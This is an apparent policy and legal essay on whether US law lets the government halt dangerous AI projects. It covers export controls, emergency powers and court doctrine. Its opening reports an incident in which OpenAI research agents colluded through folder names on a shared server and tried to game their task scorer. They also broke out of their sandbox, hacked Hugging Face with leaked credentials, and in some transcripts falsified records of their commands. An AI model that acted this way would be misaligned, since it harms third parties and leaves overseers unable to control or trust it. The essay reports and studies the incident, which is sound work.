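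The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research traced the trouble to some ExploitGym tasks that were impossible to complete because no attacker could exploit the flaws they contained. Agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same server, which ran a program called Artifactory, and they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the names of its folders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

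Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove they had solved their tasks. They didn't submit the codes because they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, though OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them looked for clues by joining an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

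The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They got into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in its platform and using login credentials that users had left exposed online. In its technical report, OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

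Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity in its research systems. On 20 July they found credentials that matched the stolen ones, among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. By then, agents had been acting outside their authorised limits for at least 12 days. The agents were only trying to get a passing grade, but this was still a loss of control in the plain sense of the term.

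OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was closed. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down one more saved version that the earlier shutdown had missed.

### What federal bodies did

No federal body is publicly known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything. The FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to Reuters sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The following week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,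 went to Washington to argue for a speedy rollout of his latest model, and planned to see officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

Members of Congress reacted more strongly, but they could only ask questions or propose laws. Two House members introduced a bill to let the government order such shutdowns. On 31 July Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI for information about its testing. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. He called it "reckless" that the company had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had already opened an investigation in August, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

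A real break-in led to briefings and letters, whereas in June a jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws had led to a binding order within days of its discovery.

The explanation most charitable to the government is that it had nothing left to order. By the time the White House spoke publicly, OpenAI had disclosed the attack and was shutting the models down itself. In Anthropic's case, the order came only after the company refused officials' request to withdraw Fable. Perhaps this government issues an order only when a company refuses to act. That would fit both cases, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI set the conditions for running the research model again and no official publicly claimed a say in them.

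Officials may have made demands in private. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". However, public remarks by Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, suggest a more relaxed view. He said in September that AI had revealed long-standing weaknesses in cybersecurity rather than creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

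On 25 September OpenAI, which had been reviewing its models' past activity on the internet, said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about potentially harmful behaviour. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the departments of Education and Commerce were among those affected. Commerce had restricted Anthropic's models in June. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reports that six days after OpenAI's announcement Cairncross warned against overregulating AI.

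### How a government would find out

CAISI, the main federal body that tests AI models before release, is small. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, put CAISI's annual allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 in free computing credits, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget, to study little more than one week of one incident.

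CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that the public had not seen. It has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But in April the administration dismissed a new director within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned a few months later. In June officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the President's new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI still wasn't publishing in November, so outsiders can no longer check its conclusions.

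A larger budget would help CAISI with testing but would not by itself give it access to everything it needs to see, because the companies cooperate voluntarily. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate their models, how to disclose incidents and what information reaches officials. An agency can test only the models that a company shows it, and it tests them in its own setting. This is a sensible way to measure hacking ability but a poor way to discover that a company has given a thousand agents the same software server and a set of impossible tasks.

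Models that never leave the company are the hardest to judge. The voluntary scheme covers models on their way to release, so, as DW pointed out, it would not have stopped a product still in testing. The research model that did most of the damage was even further outside the scheme, because OpenAI never intended to release it. It also had no customers who could complain or publish a jailbreak.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, warn that companies don't always disclose what their internal models can do, which leaves the government unsure how capable the most advanced models are. They propose that the President use his power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act to question the leading developers every quarter, including about models they use only internally. Officials would probably have learned this way that OpenAI had an internal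 model that was very good at hacking. The quarterly surveys would not have warned them of the break-in, which began and ended within a week. OpenAI also couldn't have reported what its managers didn't know, and it concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not realized in early July that the agents were communicating.

The METR investigation gives some idea of what an inspector would face. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report discloses any important removals. The researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record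 by making it appear that they had run a different command.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it worried a harsh report would discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would not have that worry, but would still have to read the same transcripts.

### Whether the evidence comes in time

One argument holds that a state will always act too late against loss of control, because the case for a shutdown becomes strong enough only after harm has occurred. Before then, the evidence consists of test results and strange log entries, each of which usually has an innocent explanation. The people best placed to interpret them work for the developer. An official who wants to overrule those people needs a strong case, because the losses from a shutdown are immediate and certain while the harm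 it would prevent is still a guess.

Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack support this argument rather well. In May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June another alert led staff to agents probing the research network from an ExploitGym run, and the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took that server offline, fixed what they could find and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as having missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

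These employees only had to stop a test. They had full access to the systems and didn't need to persuade a court. An official in Washington probably wouldn't have decided sooner.

The harm didn't settle the argument either. OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events, but METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods that their developer did not want. The difference matters for a shutdown because if the sandbox was faulty, OpenAI could repair it and carry on, but if the training had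 produced models that would break out whenever a task was hard enough, the training itself would need to stop.

Others can counter that governments move quickly once a danger is visible. The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety rules. Then Anthropic demonstrated what Mythos could do to software, and within weeks the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Its chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the idea to drug approval. Nobody had yet used Mythos to cause a disaster. So a state can act before harm occurs, at least when someone can show officials the danger and they already have in mind an enemy who would exploit it.

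Loss of control rarely comes with such a demonstration. An expert can repeat a jailbreak in an afternoon, whereas the Hugging Face attack required a thousand agents, a shared server and a broken test. When a visible incident did occur, Congress had a bill in two days, while the executive branch watched. A much worse incident would probably get a much stronger response. If agents under test had shut down a hospital, for example, the White House would very likely have wanted more than a briefing.

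But visible harm doesn't always have a clear cause. By November 2026, hurried repairs to flaws that AI had found were causing outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Democrats complained that the administration had been slow to explain the outages. The White House replaced Cairncross, the cybersecurity official, and the report mentions no order against a model.

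The reply also assumes that a country can recover from the first serious incident. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get", writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

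## National security as a legal ground in the United States

Many American statutes let an official take one particular action, such as refusing an export licence or blocking a foreign investor, once the official finds that national security requires it. No American statute lets the government close a business simply because closing it would make the country safer, so an official who is convinced that an AI model is dangerous still needs a specific legal power to stop it.

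If no statute authorizes an action, the President can only claim that the Constitution does. Harry Truman made this claim when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and he lost in the Supreme Court. Government lawyers therefore look for a statute first.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, is the broadest survey of laws that might support a federal system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. It covers eleven groups of laws and concludes that a complete system would need new legislation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree that Congress would have to act before an agency could license models, although they think emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. Stopping one project takes less legal authority than running a permanent licensing system, so the government's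 chances of stopping one are somewhat better than these conclusions suggest. Those chances depend heavily on whether foreigners are involved. Massey (2025) explains in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that the President's powers over AI models work mainly by restricting foreign investment in American companies and exports from them.

### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind the June order. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses.

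BIS can put an item on the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries, so that anyone sending it to certain countries needs a licence. It can also list a foreign company, so that exporters need a licence to sell to it. Even if neither the item nor the buyer is listed, an exporter needs a licence when it knows that the item will help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules cover exports that would help the military intelligence services of some countries. Americans also need a licence to "support" these activities through their own work, even if they export nothing.

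Under these regulations, "export" covers shipments abroad and deemed exports, and it can include posting non-public data on the internet. But the regulations generally exempt anything a developer has already published without restrictions, partly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. They therefore apply more easily to a company that keeps its weights private than to one that publishes them. If the aim is to prevent misuse, this is backwards, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

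Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic itself might have used the exemption, which covers widely disseminated software. That argument looks weak because, although many people were using Fable, Anthropic had never given them the software.

BIS can send an "is informed" letter only if it decides there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching a forbidden user or use. The letter is confidential, and an exporter that receives one can no longer claim it didn't know about the risk.

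BIS sent such a letter to the chip designer Nvidia on 26 August 2022, restricting sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later it issued a public rule on advanced chips. Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to comply, and in October 2023 BIS extended its export controls to the redesigned versions. The Nvidia letter is close to the usual pattern described in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), in which letters concern particular foreign buyers and often come before a public rule.

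Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, but the military-intelligence rule he cited applies only to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but that a worldwide licence requirement on this ground had no precedent. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account by posing as a citizen of another country, which is a practical reason to exclude all foreigners. Excluding them all still stretches a regulation that concerns the intelligence services of named countries.

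Lutnick's other ground, the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, applies whichever country the user comes from. The 2018 Act provides for an interagency process to identify these technologies, so a court might not accept BIS's view that other agencies did not need to review the June order. Even if BIS is right, the controls may only cover exports and similar transfers, so the government still has to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

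### Weights, answers and access

There are three things Anthropic might have been exporting: the model's weights, the answers it gives, or access to the running model.

Model weights are a file that someone can copy and send abroad, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the new head of BIS told his officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

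BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, although many people had already been describing it as dead. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the control on weights. Five months after taking two models offline because foreign spies might use them, the administration thus abolished the listed control that would have covered the models themselves. BIS can still restrict weights by letter, or list them again. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list, which would at least let every developer know in advance what level of ability worries the government.

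The case for controlling answers is less obvious. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein notes that some of a model's answers could qualify. If Fable wrote instructions for using a controlled hacking tool and a customer in Brazil read them, Anthropic would arguably have exported controlled technology. A soup recipe would not qualify because it is unrelated to any controlled item.

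This theory supports a ban on dangerous answers, or perhaps a duty to filter them. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government has to show that the filters don't work, which is the point it and Anthropic disagreed about in June. Another difficulty, according to Harvard Law Review, is that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never identified the controlled items that their answers might help someone build or use.

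Most of the legal dispute is about access. It is unclear whether a company exports its model when a customer in Toronto types a question and a server in Virginia returns an answer. Lutnick assumed in his order that it does, but BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Cloud companies relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

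The rules on deemed exports also pose a problem for the government. They apply only when a company "releases" technology or source code. In 2016, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item is not always enough, and neither is merely having access to it. Someone chatting with Fable never sees its weights or design.

The first of two main replies concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of the model, access may reveal the technology after all. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the version a computer runs, to the source code that people wrote. The deemed-export rule still leaves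 out object code, so the possibility of laborious copying doesn't seem to be enough to trigger the rule.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a broader case for the government. On this view, export control has always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing it exists to govern. Officials should therefore stop the export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This explains well why officials would want the power, but it doesn't show that a conversation with a model is an export.

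The critics have the better reading of the regulations, but they would find it harder to challenge a narrower order based on the "support" rule. That rule restricts what Americans do for certain foreign users, so the government wouldn't need to prove an export. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that giving access to a model could sometimes count as support. In those cases, Commerce could order a company to stop serving a Chinese military intelligence unit, though it could not easily use the rule against the customer in Toronto.

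### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying to fill this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items its regulations already cover. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Michael Lawler, told the House that physical export controls do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). He was mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centres.

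The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Critics of the June order argue that the House would have had no reason to pass a bill giving BIS power to regulate remote access if BIS already had that power. BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government can reply that legislators often pass bills just to remove doubt, and that a bill that never became law is weak evidence of what an older statute means. That is a fair point about the House, but it doesn't explain why BIS told companies for years that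 cloud services were outside its rules.

The administration has acted without waiting for the Senate, through a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre that already has the chips may need permission if it later takes on such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

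BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already banned this business. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) treats that claim with open disbelief, since the industry had spent the years after the rule building data centres on the understanding that the business was allowed. WilmerHale points to earlier BIS guidance that providing computing power as a service is not subject to the regulations.

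The November rule depends on chips that have left the United States, so it doesn't settle whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export. The rule does show that the government is willing to stretch the 2018 Act before Congress amends it. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, the government would have a much stronger basis for an order like the one in June, but it would still have to show that the model is an item the regulations cover. It would gain no new power over American users.

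### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the President declares a national emergency over a threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Treasury usually handles the details.

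One advantage of IEEPA over export control is that it isn't limited to exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A President could plausibly use the Act to stop an American developer from selling subscriptions to people in a hostile country, or to make foreign sales conditional on safety tests.

But Congress exempted "informational materials" in the Berman Amendment, so the President can't use IEEPA to stop Americans from exchanging things like books and films with foreigners. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials too. The argument is fairly strong for answers in ordinary prose but weaker for model weights, which no human can read. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear whether the exemption covers sending weights abroad. The Supreme Court has also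 become less willing to accept broad uses of IEEPA, and in February 2026 it struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under the Act.

### The Kaspersky ban

In 2019 Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which gave the Commerce Department power over technology from "foreign adversaries", a group that includes China and Russia. Under the order and the rules that followed it, the department can prohibit Americans from buying, installing or using information technology if the supplier is under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction and the risk to national security is unacceptable.

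The Commerce Department first used this power for a complete ban in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Antivirus programs can read almost everything on a computer and receive constant updates from their maker. Commerce concluded that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to exploit this access, for example by installing malicious software or withholding an update. It prohibited new sales in the United States from 20 July and updates from 29 September. Customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

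Commerce could act against Kaspersky without proving that the company had attacked anyone. It was enough that Russia had legal power over the company and that the software gave Russia an opportunity to do harm. Before acting, the department sent Kaspersky its preliminary findings, considered the company's proposals for reducing the risk, and published its reasons for rejecting them. Anthropic got far less process in June, even though it is American and Kaspersky is Russian.

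The ban is a good precedent for action against a Chinese AI service in the United States but a poor one for stopping an American project, because the department can act only when a supplier has ties to a foreign adversary. Harvard Law Review similarly rejects the 2019 order as a basis for the Anthropic controls because Trump designed it for technology coming into the country.

### Buying power and the Defense Production Act

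The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk falls under another group of laws, those on government purchasing. One statute lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers federal agencies more widely, and officials used it for the DeepSeek orders in October 2026. It is hard to see how an American company's refusal to accept contract terms amounts to sabotage by an adversary, and Rozenshtein called the designation "legally dubious".

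The government can also pressure a company through other federal contractors. The President has wide discretion to set conditions for federal contracts, as long as they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that he could require contractors to follow AI safety rules and to stop dealing with companies that break them. It calls this novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all federal contractors, and they rent out much of the computing power that AI developers use. Such a condition could therefore cut off a developer's computing power even if the developer has never sold anything to the government.

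Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to secure supplies for the military. The Act lets the President order a company to put certain contracts first and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the national defence, which Congress has defined broadly enough to include some responses to cyberattacks and pandemics. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways officials could use these powers to restrain AI development. They could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet safety requirements, or order a developer to work on something other than a dangerous model.

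Critics say that the Defense Production Act is meant to promote production, not restrict it. They made this argument against President Biden, who had used the Act only to demand information. The Institute for Law & AI found the argument legally dubious in that setting, but it is stronger against a shutdown. During the pandemic, officials used the Act to get masks and ventilators made faster, and no administration has used its allocation power since the Cold War. The Act also requires the President to find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its distribution in the ordinary civilian market. Chips might meet that test, but a President who allocated them just to leave them idle would be using the Act for the opposite of its purpose.

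Most of the Act may also have lapsed. Congress has to renew it periodically, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so the allocation power is available today only if Congress has extended it since then. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in 2026 as though the President could still use the related power to survey companies, which suggests they believed the Act was in force. The provision on voluntary agreements has no expiry date. It lets the President approve agreements among competitors and protects the participants from antitrust suits, so rival developers could use it to agree on a joint pause, though it would not bind a developer that refused to join.

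### Secrecy laws and the power to close communications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency finds that publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts for up to a year, and officials can renew it. This could keep a new training method out of the public record. But the power depends on someone applying for a patent, and AI companies can keep their methods as trade secrets instead. Even under a secrecy order, the inventor can generally go on using the method in private, because the order restricts disclosure.

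The Atomic Energy Act is much stricter. It protects "Restricted Data", meaning information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, even if a private person worked it out without any government secrets. Lawyers call such information "born secret". If the Energy Department believes that someone is about to break the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop them.

A capable enough model might work out weapon designs from public physics. The Institute for Law & AI suggests the department could therefore issue rules requiring developers to get a permit for any model that fails certain safety criteria. The institute thinks such rules are somewhat unlikely, because developers could raise serious free speech objections and the government would struggle to prove in advance that a developer had reason to expect harm. The Act would also do little about a model that is dangerous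 only because it is good at hacking.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a direct shutdown power. Lawyers often cite it as section 606, its number in the US Code. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the President can close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The device must be suitable as a navigational aid at more than five miles, because Congress was thinking of radio stations that enemy aircraft could use to navigate.

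The Institute for Law & AI notes that, on a broad reading, this provision might cover most computers and data centres, since servers give off radiation at the relevant frequencies and some AI systems could help with navigation. A judge would be unlikely to accept that servers are navigational aids. A separate part of the section lets the President close facilities for wire communication, but only during a war or the threat of one. He could use it to cut a data centre's outside connections, but probably not to stop the computing inside.

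### Other federal powers

A few other laws could stop a project in unusual circumstances. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign stakes in American companies and can recommend that the President block or undo one, which removes the investor but leaves the project running. Presidents blocked or undid six such investments between 2012 and 2024, all by Chinese investors.

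The laws against biological and chemical weapons let the government ask a court to stop someone from knowingly helping to develop such weapons. No court has applied these laws to a general tool that a third party might misuse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and several of its settlements have required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. But the FTC uses this power to protect consumers, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it suits dangers such as weapons development.

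| Law | Who holds the power | What triggers it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department, through BIS | A listed item, a dangerous user or use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Exports, including releases to foreign persons in the US; lawyers dispute whether this includes remote use of a model |
| IEEPA | President, usually acting through the Treasury | A declared emergency with a largely foreign source | Transactions with a foreign interest, except in informational materials |
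| Foreign-adversary technology rules | Commerce Department | A supplier under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, and an unacceptable risk | Sale and use of the supplier's technology in the US |
| Supply-chain statutes | Defense Secretary and other senior officials | A finding that a supplier puts government systems at risk | Federal purchases and use |
| Defense Production Act, if in force | President and six agencies | A need of national defence | Possibly a training run, by directing the chips to other work |
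| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent office, at an agency's request | A patent application that would reveal something harmful | Disclosure of the invention |
| Atomic Energy Act | Energy Department and Attorney General | Nuclear weapons information | Disclosure of that information, and possibly a model able to produce it |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President | A proclaimed war or national emergency | Certain radio devices; wire facilities in war or under threat of war |
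| Foreign investment review | President, on a committee's advice | A foreign stake that threatens national security | The investment |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Justice Department, through a court | Knowing help with such weapons | The conduct that helps |
| FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission | An unfair or deceptive practice | The practice; some settlements require deletion of a model |

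### A training run with no foreign connection

Suppose an American company is training a model for its own research in data centres it owns in Ohio. All its staff and investors are US citizens, and it has no customers and no plans to release the model. Government experts come to believe that the developers are losing control of the model. Officials want the training run to stop tonight, but the company refuses.

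Export controls would give the government little help. BIS could forbid the company to send the weights abroad, but the company wasn't planning to do that. Lutnick's letter also covered "in-country" transfers, but the regulations use that term for a change of user or use within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover moving the model from one Ohio building to another. A government lawyer might argue under the "support" rule that a model able to design a biological weapon supports the making of one. But the company would have to know that it was assisting a weapons project, and in this case there isn't one.

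The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) offers a slightly stronger legal ground. The government could say that Chinese spies want to steal the model's weights, which would give the emergency a foreign source, but it would still need a foreign interest in the transaction it wanted to block. It could stop the company from importing more servers from Taiwan, which would hamper the next training run but not the current one. It might be able to stop the current run if a fund from Abu Dhabi owned part of the company, because officials could then argue that a foreigner had an interest in the company's property. They could also have the investment reviewed, but forcing the fund to sell its shares would not stop the training run.

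The rules that Commerce used against Kaspersky don't apply to an American supplier, but they might apply if the company had built its model on open weights from Moonshot, as the maker of Cursor did. Commerce could then claim that the company was using technology from a supplier under Chinese jurisdiction. Officials would be stopping the run because of where the base model came from, even though they were worried about what the new model might do.

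The government can't use the procurement laws to exclude the company's products, because the company sells it nothing. The government would have more leverage over a company that rented its chips from Amazon, because it could put a condition in Amazon's federal contracts. But writing such a condition takes time, and the officials in this example want the run to stop tonight.

The Invention Secrecy Act applies only if the company seeks a patent, and the FTC's consumer protection powers don't apply because no consumers are involved. The biological weapons laws would apply if the company were knowingly building a weapon, but not to an accident with a research model.

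That leaves the Defense Production Act, the Atomic Energy Act and section 706, and lawyers could argue seriously about each. If the Defense Production Act is in force, the President could order the company to give its chips to an urgent government project. Supporters of the order would stress how broadly Congress defined national defence. Opponents would answer that Congress meant the Act to increase production, and that a project invented just to occupy the chips is a pretext. The order would look much more genuine if the Pentagon really needed the computing power.

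To use the Atomic Energy Act, the government would need evidence that the model could produce nuclear weapons information. It could then argue that the model would disclose secrets to employees without a security clearance, even if nobody outside the company saw its answers. A judge might accept this as a reason to restrict who uses the model or what they ask it. Stopping the training would be a bigger step, because training a model is not the same as disclosing the information it can produce. To use section 706, the President would have to declare an emergency and persuade a court that the data centre counts as a radio device or, in wartime, a wire facility.

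Few real companies are as isolated as this one. American AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so BIS could send an "is informed" letter that bars those researchers from working with the weights. Its legal position here would be fairly strong, because staff who handle the weights have access to the technology itself. Such a company might lose half its team overnight, but its American engineers could legally keep the run going.

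## What US courts would allow

The President could order the Ohio company to stop its training run even if no statute authorized the order, and the company would sue. Both sides would argue about *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's 1952 decision on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that President Truman could not seize most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that the army in Korea would run short of weapons. On 8 April he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills and keep them running, relying on his general powers as President and commander in chief. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to give such an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress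 had considered and rejected a power to seize plants during labour disputes in 1947.

Lawyers now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a President's power depends on what Congress has done. That power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain. His power is weakest when he defies the will of Congress, and he then wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

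An order forbidding a company to send its model weights to a Chinese military laboratory would have congressional authorization, because export controls exist to stop that kind of transfer. Lutnick claimed the same authorization for the June order, but he had it only if using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The Ohio order would fall in the twilight zone, since Congress has not said whether a President may stop a domestic training run. Jackson expected such cases to depend more on events than on legal theory. A judge would probably be lenient toward the government if the model had already broken into a hospital's computers, and much less lenient if officials had only worrying test results. The company's lawyers would argue that the President is defying the will of Congress, which has not passed the AI shutdown bills before it. That argument was stronger in 1952, because Congress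 had voted down a similar power.

If a President used emergency sanctions to stop Americans from sending AI-written essays abroad, and a court found that the essays were exempt "informational materials", he would clearly be defying Congress.

Even if a statute authorizes the President to act, the government may have to compensate the company. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, which would matter if officials seized the model's weights for their own use. A company would have a weaker claim if officials only ordered it to stop doing something dangerous. In 1887, the Supreme Court let Kansas close its breweries without compensating the owners.

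### Free speech

A company would probably also argue that the order violates the First Amendment. This argument is strongest against a prior restraint, an order that prevents someone from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

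The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only limit the magazine's freedom to publish. The same reasoning would appeal to a judge deciding whether a developer could publish the weights of a model able to design weapons. But the decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information, and the magazine published its article.

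Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, brought the best-known case on whether computer code is speech. He had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it because the rules treated encryption as a munition. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with him that the licensing system was a prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and the system did not provide for prompt review by a judge. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

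The panel protected source code because cryptographers read and write it to exchange ideas, and it was also careful not to say that all software is speech. Nobody reads model weights in this way, although researchers do publish them for others to study. A developer would find it easier to argue from the panel's objection to official discretion. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let him change the list of Mythos customers whenever he liked, and that sort of power troubled the judges in Bernstein's case.

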